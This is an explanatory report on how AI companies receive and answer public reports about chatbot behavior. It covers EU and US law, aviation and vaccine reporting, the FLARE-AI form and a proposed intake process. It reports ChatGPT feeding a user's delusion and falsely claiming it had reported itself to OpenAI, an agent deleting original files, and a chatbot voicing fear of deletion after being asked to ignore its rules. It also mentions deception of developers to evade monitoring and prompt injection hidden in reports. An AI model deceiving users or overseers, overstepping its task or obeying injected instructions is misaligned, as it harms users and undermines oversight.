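Even a report that an AI has labeled "confirmed" may need a human check. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's model Mythos used it to scan curl's code on Stenberg's behalf. The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", but "confirmed" reflected only the AI's confidence. After several hours of work, curl's security team concluded that one was a real, minor vulnerability, another was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. The scan was still useful because it also described about 20 other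 bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

### Why good writing became weaker evidence

Before language models, a detailed report about a flaw in curl took hours to write and required some knowledge of the code. People who had found nothing seldom made the effort, so a detailed report was more likely to be genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of reports are genuine, and that 80% of the genuine ones and 10% of the others are well written. A well-written report then has a 59% chance of being genuine. If everyone starts using a language model and every report is well written, that chance drops to 15%, the share of all reports that are genuine.

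Spending less time writing a report doesn't reduce the time needed to review it. Stenberg wrote in 2024 that "the better crap we get, the worse the problem gets," because his team could usually dismiss a terrible report within minutes but took much longer to disprove a long, attractive one.

Better AI tools have made more of the reports worth reading, but a polished report still may not describe a real vulnerability. In *Daniel's week* (April 11, 2026), an email about his work, Stenberg counted seven new reports. He wrote that their quality was high and that most reporters had used AI, but the team confirmed only one vulnerability. Many recent reports had described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which can be useful for a software project to know about but aren't the vulnerabilities the reporters thought they had found.

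Some companies also pay more for better reports. For the most serious kind of code injection in Copilot, Microsoft offers $30,000 for a high-quality report and $10,000 for a low-quality one. The extra money is well spent if it rewards a reliable demonstration and a clearly identified cause, but less so if reviewers are partly rewarding smooth prose, which has become much easier to produce.

People who report a chatbot's behavior may well ask a chatbot to help them write the report. ChatGPT had already drafted Brooks's mistaken warnings to government agencies. A model can make a delusion look like a professional security report, with headings, severity ratings and technical vocabulary. It can do the same for the account of a frightened mother who has seen one dangerous message on her son's phone and doesn't know how to describe it. Triage staff will believe the delusion if they trust polished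 reports, and will miss the mother's report if they reject anything that sounds like AI. They would do better to ask both people for the conversation and the date of the message that worried them.

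## What must a company do with a report by law?

No law found as of early December 2026 requires an AI company to answer every report about its model's behavior. The three-day deadlines in bug bounty rules are voluntary. People in the European Union have the clearest right to a reply, but only when they report illegal content. California lets the public report AI disasters to the state, but reports like those from Allan Brooks and Jane Doe would not qualify.

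### Reporting illegal content in the EU

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. Under the final text (Council of the European Union, 2022), anyone can report a specific item they consider illegal, even if they don't use the service.

If the reporter leaves an email address, the company must confirm receipt "without undue delay". It must then decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the reporter what it decided and how to challenge the decision. The reporter should be told even if the company leaves the content alone, since that is also a decision. The article sets no deadline in days.

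Article 16 allows a company to automate the whole process. If it does, it must disclose this when it announces the decision, but not when it confirms receipt.

The company's reporting tool must make it easy to explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location and confirm that the report is made in good faith. The law is less clear about reports emailed to the support desk instead. *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)*, a legal paper, discusses whether the duty to decide diligently covers every notice or only those sent through the tool. The law's wording supports the narrower reading, because it refers to notices that companies receive "under the mechanisms" they have set up. If so, a person who writes to the wrong address could lose the right to a diligent decision without knowing it.

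Article 12 requires online services to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, and OpenAI has designated its AI help chat for this purpose. The company's phone agent can't connect callers to a person, so compliance probably depends on how reliably a person joins the chat when a user needs one.

In an emergency, Article 18 may matter more. It requires a hosting company to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A stalking victim's report could contain such information. Doe lives in San Francisco, so she could not rely on this rule.

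### Does a chatbot's own answer count?

The DSA clearly covers some material made with AI. If a user makes a sexual image of a woman with Grok and posts it on a social network, the network is storing something a user provided, so the woman can report it there under Article 16. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that host users' content to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

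An answer in a private chat is harder to classify. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of the chatbot they build, called GPTs. The argument is strongest for custom GPTs, which other people can open, and weaker for answers, which OpenAI's model writes in reply to the user's prompt. But Article 16 refers to illegal items on a company's service without specifying who wrote them. No ruling found so far settles the question.

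Article 6 protects hosting companies from liability for illegal material they don't know about, but only if a user provided it. If OpenAI argued that its model's answers aren't user content, it could hardly rely on that protection for them.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI assistant to get that status. The designation brings extra duties from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks from its service, including harm to users' mental well-being, and pay for independent audits. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to 6% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026).

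The designation doesn't settle whether Article 16 covers a chatbot's answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission designated ChatGPT because it can search the web, and that the status of the chat function remains open. Lawyers also disagree about whether search engines are hosting services. The new duties could push OpenAI to study how often ChatGPT reinforces delusions, but they don't entitle a deluded user's sister to a reply. Article 16 has no minimum number of users, so if it covers chatbot answers, it would also apply to smaller services.

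OpenAI has a web form for Article 16 notices. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the ordinary ChatGPT interface as well as search and custom GPTs, and explains how the company counts these notices. This suggests OpenAI accepts notices about chats, though it may be doing more than it thinks the law requires.

Even if Article 16 covers the answers, most dangerous ones probably aren't illegal. The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A 500-calorie diet is dangerous for a 13-year-old, but describing one isn't obviously a crime. When CCDH tested OpenAI's form, its researchers filed all 20 reports under "Violence and self-harm" and received one reply, after seven days. OpenAI could argue that it owed no reply because nobody had alleged illegality. Not answering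 the other 19 reports was poor service, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. Reporting a threat, a defamatory claim about a real person or an image of child sexual abuse would be a better test.

### Disclosing that an AI is replying

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. The EU postponed other parts of the act in July, but The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, notes that this date did not change. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

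Under European Commission guidelines (2026), the duty to disclose AI use covers customer support and complaints chatbots, as well as AI hotlines for reporting incidents. It applies to email, phone calls and live chat, even if the system sends only a single reply. A company doesn't have to disclose AI use if the chatbot is obviously an AI, but this exception is narrow. According to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions isn't enough. Cursor's bot, which signed its emails "Sam", would now have to identify itself as an AI to customers in the EU.

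A simple automatic response, such as an out-of-office message, needs no AI label because the act doesn't treat that software as AI. A model-drafted reply also needs no label if a support worker has "properly reviewed" and sent it. The Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to get around the rule.

Much depends on what counts as a proper review. A support worker could just correct the spelling in a draft, or check every claim against the conversation log. Under a different rule, which covers AI-written articles about matters of public interest, the Commission expects human reviewers to examine the substance and check facts. If regulators applied that standard to support replies, a worker who approved "our chatbot told your brother to stop eating" without checking the log would not have reviewed it properly.

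The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated in November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in most EU languages.

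An honest label tells the recipient who or what wrote a reply, but not whether anyone checked the report.

### Reporting serious incidents to governments

Some laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. A company may first hear of such an incident from a member of the public, but these laws mostly cover what the company tells the government.

The AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report them to national regulators. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists December 2, 2027, as the earliest date on which the high-risk rules will apply. Article 55, which is more relevant to chatbots, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response.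 The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The template is for developers, not for members of the public who want to report a problem.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, lets the public report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where anyone can do so confidentially. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models).

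Few ordinary users could give a good answer to the third item. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

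An analysis from the California Legislature describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Psychological harm to one person falls far below that threshold. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer, so Brooks could not have used the channel to report that ChatGPT had lied to him. A suicide after months of conversations would probably not count either, unless the developer had lost control of the model.

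Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. Cal OES doesn't promise a reply to people who use the portal, and they may have trouble finding out what others have reported. According to CalMatters (2025), people can't use public records requests to obtain incident reports from companies or their employees. The state will start publishing summaries in 2027.

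New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information, it creates a public channel with the same four items. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state can enforce the law, but individuals can't sue under it, so it won't help someone whose report a company has ignored.

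### When a support reply creates liability

A company can also be liable for what its support desk writes. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already traveled. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

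Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Moffatt won C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

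Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that he reasonably relied on it, and that doing so cost him money.

Suppose support tells the woman with the deluded brother, "Our safety team has your report and will contact your brother today." She cancels her trip to see him, but nobody has told the safety team. Although she has relied on a false statement, she might struggle to prove what difference her visit would have made, whereas Moffatt could calculate his loss by subtracting one fare from another.

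A company's best defense is often that the customer did not reasonably rely on the statement. OpenAI's help page warns users not to assume that a call has created a report. That warning could help the company if a caller later claimed to have relied on what the phone agent said, but after *Moffatt* a warning on a separate page might not be enough. A company could also point to its contract terms. Air Canada tried this but never gave the tribunal the relevant terms, so the tribunal did not decide whether they would have protected the company.

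The reasoning in *Moffatt* could also apply to ChatGPT's false claim that it had reported itself to OpenAI. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that ChatGPT was responsible for its own statements. But Brooks was suspicious enough to email the company himself, which makes it hard to show that he relied on the claim. *Moffatt* was also decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

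In *Moffatt*, a support representative also admitted a fault. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, the Air Canada representative wrote that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Rivers mentioned the email but based his decision on the chatbot's answer, the airline's carelessness and Moffatt's reliance. The representative had the evidence before admitting the fault, but nobody has shown that the person who sent Brooks the "critical failure" email also had the evidence first.

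### Does a report or a promise create a duty?

A report can weaken a company's defense that it didn't know about a danger. Under the DSA, for example, a hosting company loses its protection from liability for users' illegal content if it learns about the content and doesn't act quickly, and a detailed Article 16 notice can count as that knowledge. The company can answer that the notice was too vague, or that a diligent reviewer could not have recognized the content as illegal without a detailed legal examination. It can also point out that the DSA imposes no general duty to monitor what it stores.

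In a US negligence case, a report can help show that the company should have foreseen the harm, and Doe's lawyers use her November 2025 report this way. The defense is that an accusation is not proof, and that knowing about a danger doesn't automatically create a duty to protect one person from another. The second point is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs in American law, although a company that supplied the stalker's tools has a weaker defense than a bystander would.

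A company's broken promise to review a report may also give the user grounds to sue. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's ex-boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her. She said that a Yahoo employee promised to have them dealt with, but that nothing happened for about two months. A US federal appeals court ruled that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users publish, blocked her negligence claim. It let her pursue the claim that Yahoo had broken a promise she relied on.

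OpenAI's reply to Doe was less definite. The company said it was "carefully reviewing the information provided", and it could argue that this described its work and didn't promise action. Doe would also have to show that she relied on the reply, for example by waiting to go to the police. Section 230 may protect AI companies less than it protected Yahoo, because it covers liability for other people's content, and a chatbot writes its own answers.

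The judges in *Barnes* noted that a company could avoid this kind of liability by making clear that it didn't intend to be bound. That gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague replies, but a vague reply offers poor protection if it still falsely implies that someone is investigating. A reply such as "We received your message on November 5" is safer and more honest.

### Duties to the person who reports

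The table shows what a company owes the reporter under the DSA, the AI Act and the two state laws. Contracts, negligence law and other statutes may add duties in a particular case.

| Type of report | Duty to acknowledge | Duty to assess | Duty to explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content from a user, reported to a hosting service in the EU | Yes, if the reporter gives contact details | Yes | Yes: the decision, ways to challenge it and any use of automation |
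| Illegal content written by the chatbot itself, in the EU | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Harmful but legal answers, including those that feed a delusion | None found | None found | None found |
| Claims that a model is conscious or has made a discovery | None found | None found | None found |
| Critical safety incident in California, or in New York from January 2027 | None found | None found, but the developer must report qualifying incidents to the state | None found |

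## What would a better intake process look like?

Most people who report a chatbot's behavior have no legal right to an answer, so AI companies would be improving their replies largely by choice. They could borrow from aviation, medicine and software security, where organizations have handled unverified reports for decades. These organizations confirm that a report has arrived, ask for details and sometimes act on it, without endorsing its claims.

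### Reports from pilots

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects reports of hazards and mistakes from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. People can report online or by mail, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* mentions postage-free forms in places such as crew rooms. The paper form has a tear-off strip with the reporter's contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, according to *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older Federal Aviation Administration document.

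The strip proves only that somebody filed a report about a particular incident. It may take a while to arrive because NASA analyzes the report first. During the analysis, someone may phone the reporter to clarify a point. This has to happen before NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter.

At least two qualified people assess each report to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary's page on the system. NASA sorts every report into broad categories, but fewer than 20% end up in its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. If several people describe the same event, NASA combines their reports into one record. It promptly passes urgent information to the FAA. It sends reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the reporter's identity.

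NASA cannot repair a faulty navigation aid, so it alerts the people who can. NASA's *Program Outputs* says it does this so that they can "investigate the allegation". An AI company's support desk could also label the reports it forwards as allegations. Engineers who read "alleged: the chatbot told a user to stop taking his medication" would know that they still have to check whether it happened.

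SKYbrary warns that people often treat ASRS reports as reliable statistics, which they are not. If reports of delusions doubled after a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, an AI company couldn't tell from the count alone whether ChatGPT had become more dangerous or more people had found the form.

### Reports from patients and security researchers

Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone about health problems after a vaccination. The reporter gets a reference number, and staff may request medical records if the problem is serious. The agencies state that a report doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the problem. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which covers medicines as well as vaccines, asks people to report a suspected side effect even if they aren't certain.

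James Laidler, an American doctor, once tested VAERS by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report, somebody contacted him, and he agreed to let them delete it. Accepting the report did little harm because VAERS had not endorsed it, though critics can fairly call its acceptance a weakness.

The same openness helped expose a real danger in 1999. After VAERS received 15 reports of a serious bowel problem in babies who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine, health officials recommended suspending its use while they investigated. Studies then confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. Officials acted before they knew whether the vaccine had caused the problem. An AI company could likewise restrict a feature without first telling everyone who reported a problem that they were right.

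The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University connects researchers who find software flaws with the companies whose products they tested. Its public notes can list a company's product as affected, not affected or unknown. "Unknown" would be accurate for most behavior reports on the day they arrive. CERT/CC also normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no fix exists, so everyone has a deadline.

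NASA, the health agencies and CERT/CC don't make the aircraft, vaccines or software they receive reports about. An AI company that assesses reports about its own chatbot has more reason than they do to find nothing wrong.

### Forms for reporting AI flaws

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. The longest form, from the nonprofit MITRE, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven. Only three of the 12 systems let people stay anonymous. After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built their own open-source form, also called FLARE-AI.

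The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the normal submission and directs the person to the authorities, because even sending the evidence could be illegal. The other answers determine which further questions appear. The form has up to 30 fields but requires only six.

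The table shows how Brooks might have filled in its main fields.

| Field | Required? | What Brooks could have entered |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter identifier | Yes | An email address |
| AI system | Yes | ChatGPT |
| Type of flaw | Yes | False claims and constant agreement |
| Description | Yes | What ChatGPT wrote about his theory, the NSA and the energy shield |
| Type of harm | Yes | Psychological |
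| Date | Yes | May 2025, starting on May 6 |
| Session identifier, for finding the log | No | Links to his conversations |
| Steps to reproduce the flaw | No | None |
| Statistics on the flaw | No | Reassurance every time he asked for a reality check, more than 50 times |
| People affected | No | Himself |
| Location | No | Ontario, Canada |
| Policies it may violate | No | Unknown |
| Evidence files | No | The transcript |
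| Public disclosure | No | None yet |

Longpre and colleagues list a reporter identifier as required but describe contact details as optional, so the identifier may not have to be a name. FLARE-AI can also use the type of harm to suggest which team inside a company should get the report, which might have prevented Brooks from getting advice about his settings.

Several AI developers asked to replace the conversation number that reporters type in with a better identifier, such as an automatically generated link. Academics pointed out that sycophancy can look minor in one conversation and still do serious damage across millions. FLARE-AI therefore rates severity separately for the individual and for society.

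The form's designers moved the question about harm ahead of the description so that it would guide what people write. This may help a security researcher, but it could push a frightened person to choose an interpretation before saying what happened. A mother who has just selected "psychological harm" may describe her son's illness at length and forget to include the chatbot's message.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to improvements such as an "unknown" option. The organizations consulted included AI developers, universities and bug bounty platforms, but none represented people who have had delusions while using chatbots. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the form increases reporting or speeds up triage.

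### Sharing reports and settling disputes

FLARE-AI can send one report to several AI developers, government agencies and public databases. It builds on a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a shared center for distributing reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a center could work. Organizations would subscribe to tags, so Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and receive every report with that label.

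Sharing reports makes sense for problems like the one Brooks reported, since Claude and Gemini answered excerpts from his conversation much as ChatGPT did. But someone who sends one report to five organizations may receive five courteous replies and take each one as confirmation. FLARE-AI's design lets companies send reporters status updates, but the paper doesn't specify what those updates should contain.

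An earlier proposal has more to say about disputes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Their report template has four parts:

- information about the company, the system and the reporter
- a description of the flaw, including whether it is a one-off or systematic error
- an explanation of how it contradicts the company's description of the model
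- one or more sample inputs, with the outputs they produced

The company would first check whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behavior contradicts the company's own description. If it rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine company data that the reporter isn't allowed to see. This access would be useful for behavior reports because the company often holds the only complete log.

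A company could try to avoid criticism by describing its model vaguely. To prevent this, Cattell and colleagues would have the rules cover any sufficiently common use, even one the company hadn't planned for. If many people used a chatbot for emotional support, for example, the company couldn't dismiss their reports by saying it had built an office assistant.

The proposal is less suited to reports like Brooks's, which depend on a long conversation rather than a few samples. But it does distinguish errors that matter only in large numbers from errors that should not happen even once. Telling a diabetic child to skip insulin is clearly the second kind.

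Organizers tried this approach at the DEF CON 32 security conference. Participants received descriptions of the model's purpose and limits, submitted reports with statistical evidence and could take disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues consider the trial proof that outsiders can do structured testing at scale. The trial provides little evidence of how the process would work for distressed members of the public.

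### Adler's advice on support staff

Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT Driving User* that Steven Adler, who studied Brooks's transcript, recommends staffing support teams with people trained to handle traumatic experiences like the one Brooks reported. Training would help a support worker recognize that advice about ChatGPT's settings was the wrong answer. But the worker would also need permission to open the log, or a quick way to reach someone who can.

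Adler also wants companies to stop misleading users about what their AI can do. When Brooks tried to report ChatGPT through ChatGPT, it could have told him it had no way to contact OpenAI and given him a link to the reporting form. This change would probably take little work, and it would help people who never think of writing to support.

His other suggestions, as Nolan reports, include making proper use of safety tools and nudging people to end long chats and start new ones. These would mainly reduce how many people need to file a report. His advice draws heavily on the Brooks case, which he studied unusually closely, but he hasn't tested his recommendations on a support desk.

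### A process for behavior reports

A company could combine these ideas with what is known about chatbots and belief. Its form would start by asking, "Is anyone in danger now?" If the sender answers yes, a trained person would read the message within an hour, and the remaining questions could wait. Software would also look for danger in all other reports and in help chat messages, because people in trouble often use the wrong form.

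The form then asks for the conversation. A button next to each chatbot answer can attach the conversation's identifier, so nobody has to paste in thousands of messages. The account holder chooses whether staff may read one answer, one conversation or everything from a certain period. The company immediately stops any scheduled deletion of those chats, since a slow investigation could outlast a limit like SpaceXSI's 30 days.

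Reporters who don't own the account, such as a worried sister, can't give this consent. The company would need a published rule for when its staff may open the account owner's conversations to investigate danger or abuse. The sister should know before she submits the form that she may never learn what the conversations contained.

Next, the form separates events from interpretation with three questions:

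- What did the chatbot write or do? Please copy its exact words if you can.
- Did you see this yourself, or did someone tell you about it?
- What do you think it means?

When asked what the AI said, a user might answer, "It admitted that it's alive," which mixes the AI's words with his interpretation of them. A support worker can then ask him which of the AI's sentences he means. The company also keeps his interpretation, because it may show that he is unwell or that he has noticed something the staff missed.

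During the assessment, a reviewer marks each claim as confirmed, contradicted, not found or impossible to check. In serious cases, a second person reviews the findings. If staff try to reproduce the behavior, they record the number of attempts. If the problem doesn't appear in *n* independent attempts, its rate is at most about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 30 such attempts, the company can tell the reporter that the problem probably occurs less than 10% of the time under those conditions.

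The company then links reports that describe the same problem, as NASA does, and counts them instead of closing the later ones as duplicates. Finally, it tells the reporter what it found, including anything it couldn't check.

| Step | Support for it so far |
|---|---|
| Ask about danger first | NASA passes on urgent information promptly; untested for AI reports |
| Attach the conversation's identifier | Microsoft's bug bounty uses one, and developers asked for better ones in FLARE-AI |
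| Stop the deletion of relevant chats | Proposal only |
| Separate events from interpretation | Proposal only |
| Have two people review serious cases | Standard practice in aviation |
| Count attempts to reproduce the behavior | Common in security testing; tried for AI at DEF CON |
| Link related reports | Standard practice in aviation |
| Say what nobody has checked yet | Indirect support from experiments on chatbots and belief |
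| Report the outcome | EU law requires it for some illegal content; effect on beliefs untested |

Aviation's long experience shows that some of these steps are practical, but pilots are trained professionals reporting on a familiar machine. The process could work less well for people who love or fear the chatbot they are reporting.

### What the first reply should contain

The first reply should tell the reporter what the company received, what it has and hasn't checked, what happens next and by what date, and what help is available now. If somebody may be in danger, the reply should begin with that help. The writer can be kind about the person's distress but should describe every unchecked event as something the reporter said happened.

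Suppose a woman writes that a chatbot has told her it is conscious and afraid of being deleted. She adds that she has hardly slept for three nights because she is trying to save it. A support worker could send her this invented reply:

> Three nights with almost no sleep sounds exhausting. Please contact a doctor today, and tell someone you trust how you are feeling. If you feel unsafe, call your local emergency number.
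>
> We received your report at 9:40 this morning, November 16. Your case number is 5120. You told us that our chatbot wrote that it is conscious and afraid of being deleted.
>
> I have read your message. Nobody has opened the conversation yet, so we don't know what the chatbot wrote.
>
> A safety reviewer will read the conversation you shared. We will write to you by November 20, even if the review isn't finished. The chatbot can't send us reports, so please reply to this email if anything changes.
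>
> Dana, Support

The company should send this reply only if Dana exists, has read the message and has placed the case in the reviewer's queue. If software wrote and sent the reply, the reply should say so and leave out the line about reading the message. A deadline is useful only if someone checks whether the company meets it.

### Three reports, step by step

A reviewer opens the sleepless woman's conversation and finds that on November 14 the chatbot wrote, "I am afraid of being deleted." Two messages earlier, she had asked it to ignore its rules and speak as its true self. In its second reply, the company confirms that the chatbot wrote the sentence and mentions her request, since both are in the log. The company adds that the log can't show whether the chatbot felt fear and that it has no test that could settle the question.

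This reply doesn't congratulate her on a discovery or tell her that science has ruled it out. If she still hasn't slept, her sleep matters more than the argument about consciousness, and someone trained for such conversations should write the reply. The company could pass the case to researchers who study claims of consciousness, but it shouldn't tell her about this unless it has done it.

The next report comes from a woman whose former housemate is sending her abuse from fake accounts. She believes he writes the messages with the company's chatbot, and she attaches four of them. She adds that he has started waiting outside her office. She answers yes to the danger question, so a trained person reads the report within the hour.

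In its first reply, the company tells her how to contact the police and a local support service, and advises her to keep the original messages. It also asks whether the housemate can read her email, since he might see the reply. It warns her that it may not be able to describe what is in his account.

A reviewer searches the housemate's conversations and finds the text of three of the four messages. The company suspends his account under its harassment rules without mentioning her in its notice to him. It tells her that it has finished the review and taken action against an account, but that he may be able to open another or use a different chatbot. If the reviewer had found nothing, the company would tell her that it hadn't found the messages in the account she named, though he could still have sent them.

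If the housemate had written first, accusing her of harassing him, he would have received the same kind of first reply, and staff would have linked the two cases by searching for both names. The company would not have told either person that it believed them before anyone had looked at the logs.

The last report is from a bookkeeper who asked an AI agent to delete duplicate invoices, and the agent deleted the originals too. The most useful immediate help is advice on restoring the files and cutting off the agent's access to the folder. This advice is sound whatever caused the deletion.

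Staff copy the folder and the instructions to a test account and run the agent 20 times. The agent deletes originals in seven runs, or 35%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 59%, but the company can confirm the problem is real. It tells the bookkeeper how many runs it did, and warns other users if they might lose files before a repair is ready.

After the repair, the agent passes 20 runs in a row. If it still failed 15% of the time, it would have about a 4% chance of passing all 20. Staff then add the case to the tests they run on every new version, as Cattell and colleagues recommend, because an old flaw can return when a model changes.

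### Testing the replies

A company could test this process with the same matched reports that could help explain why replies echo the reporter. It could invent 60 incidents and write two identical reports about each, one with a log that confirms the report and one with a log that doesn't. For 30 incidents that involve a dispute, it could add an opposing report from the other person. It would then run all 150 reports through both the old process and the new one.

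Two raters would read each first reply without knowing which process produced it. They would compare every factual claim with a record of what the writer had opened before sending the reply. "You told us that the agent deleted your invoices" would pass. "We're sorry that our agent deleted your invoices" would fail if nobody had checked the log, even if the log later showed that it was true. The main score would be the share of replies with at least one unchecked claim.

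If 90 of the 150 old replies contained such a claim and only 15 of the new ones did, the rate would have fallen from 60% to 10%. If none of the new replies contained one, the true rate would probably be below 2%, assuming the 150 reports were independent. But the reports describe only 60 incidents, so they are not independent, and a more cautious upper limit would be 5%.

For the opposing reports, the raters would also look for replies that can't both be true, such as telling each person that the other broke the rules.

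A company could get a perfect score by sending everyone only a case number. The test should also measure how quickly dangerous cases reach a person, whether the final replies distinguish true reports from false ones, and whether the advice is useful. Volunteers could read the first replies and answer one more question, "Has the company confirmed this report?" If many answered yes for Dana's email, its careful wording would have failed, even if the raters had scored it highly.

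### Objections to the process

Critics could reasonably object to the cost. In the earlier invented example, reading a month's flagged messages took about 27 full-time employees, and 950 of the messages were serious. A half-hour log check on each of those would add 475 hours, or about three more employees. Long conversations and second reviews would add more time. Promising that someone will read urgent reports within an hour also requires night staff. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes more than four full-time people, before holidays and sick leave.

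A small company may not be able to afford this, but it could still send accurate first replies, which cost almost nothing, and tell people that it investigates only certain kinds of report. NASA doesn't fully analyze every report either.

The process also creates a privacy risk, because it encourages staff to read some of the most personal conversations people have. Limiting access to named reviewers and recording every time someone opens a log would reduce that risk. FLARE-AI avoids storing reports by default and lets reporters choose who receives them. Its design also includes software that checks reports for personal information. But a company can't warn a reporter about a problem later if it has deleted their contact details. It could follow NASA's example by keeping those details until the case is closed and then separating them from the findings.

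Company lawyers may reasonably worry that a precise finding will become evidence in a lawsuit, since "our chatbot gave your daughter dangerous advice" is a much clearer admission than "we take safety seriously". But OpenAI's replies to Brooks and Jane Doe ended up in court even though they were vague and sympathetic. A company that distinguishes checked facts from allegations at least avoids admitting to things that never happened.

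Aviation offers only a partial answer. The FAA generally can't use an ASRS report to punish the person who filed it, except for information about accidents or crimes, which encourages pilots to admit mistakes. Similar protection could help AI company employees and outside researchers. It would do little for a ChatGPT user's sister, who has no mistake to confess, and it wouldn't protect the company from her lawsuit.

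Some people will find the replies cold. Dana's email expresses sympathy for the woman's exhaustion, which doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is conscious, but the woman may have hoped to hear that she had saved the chatbot. The experiments on flattery suggest that companies could drop much of their praise without annoying people, though none tested a reply to someone in her state. If the new replies made people stop writing in, the company would have to change them, even if every sentence was accurate.

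People will also try to game the process. Customers with billing problems will claim to be in danger if that lets them reach a person, and staff will lose a few minutes on each of them. Punishing false alarms would probably be a mistake, because it could deter people who aren't sure whether their situation counts. Forged screenshots are less of a problem if reviewers open the company's own copy of the conversation. The company can count separate accounts as well as reports, so that 40 reports from one person aren't mistaken for reports from 40 people, though one person can open several accounts.

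A report of prompt injection may include the hidden instructions that hijacked an AI agent, and an AI support agent that reads the report could follow them too. The software that sorts these reports should therefore not be able to issue refunds, change accounts or open other people's conversations.

The company can also make its own numbers look better by marking difficult claims "impossible to check". An outside panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose could reopen a random sample of those cases each month and see how many it can check. The panel would need access to the logs, so a few more people would see private conversations.
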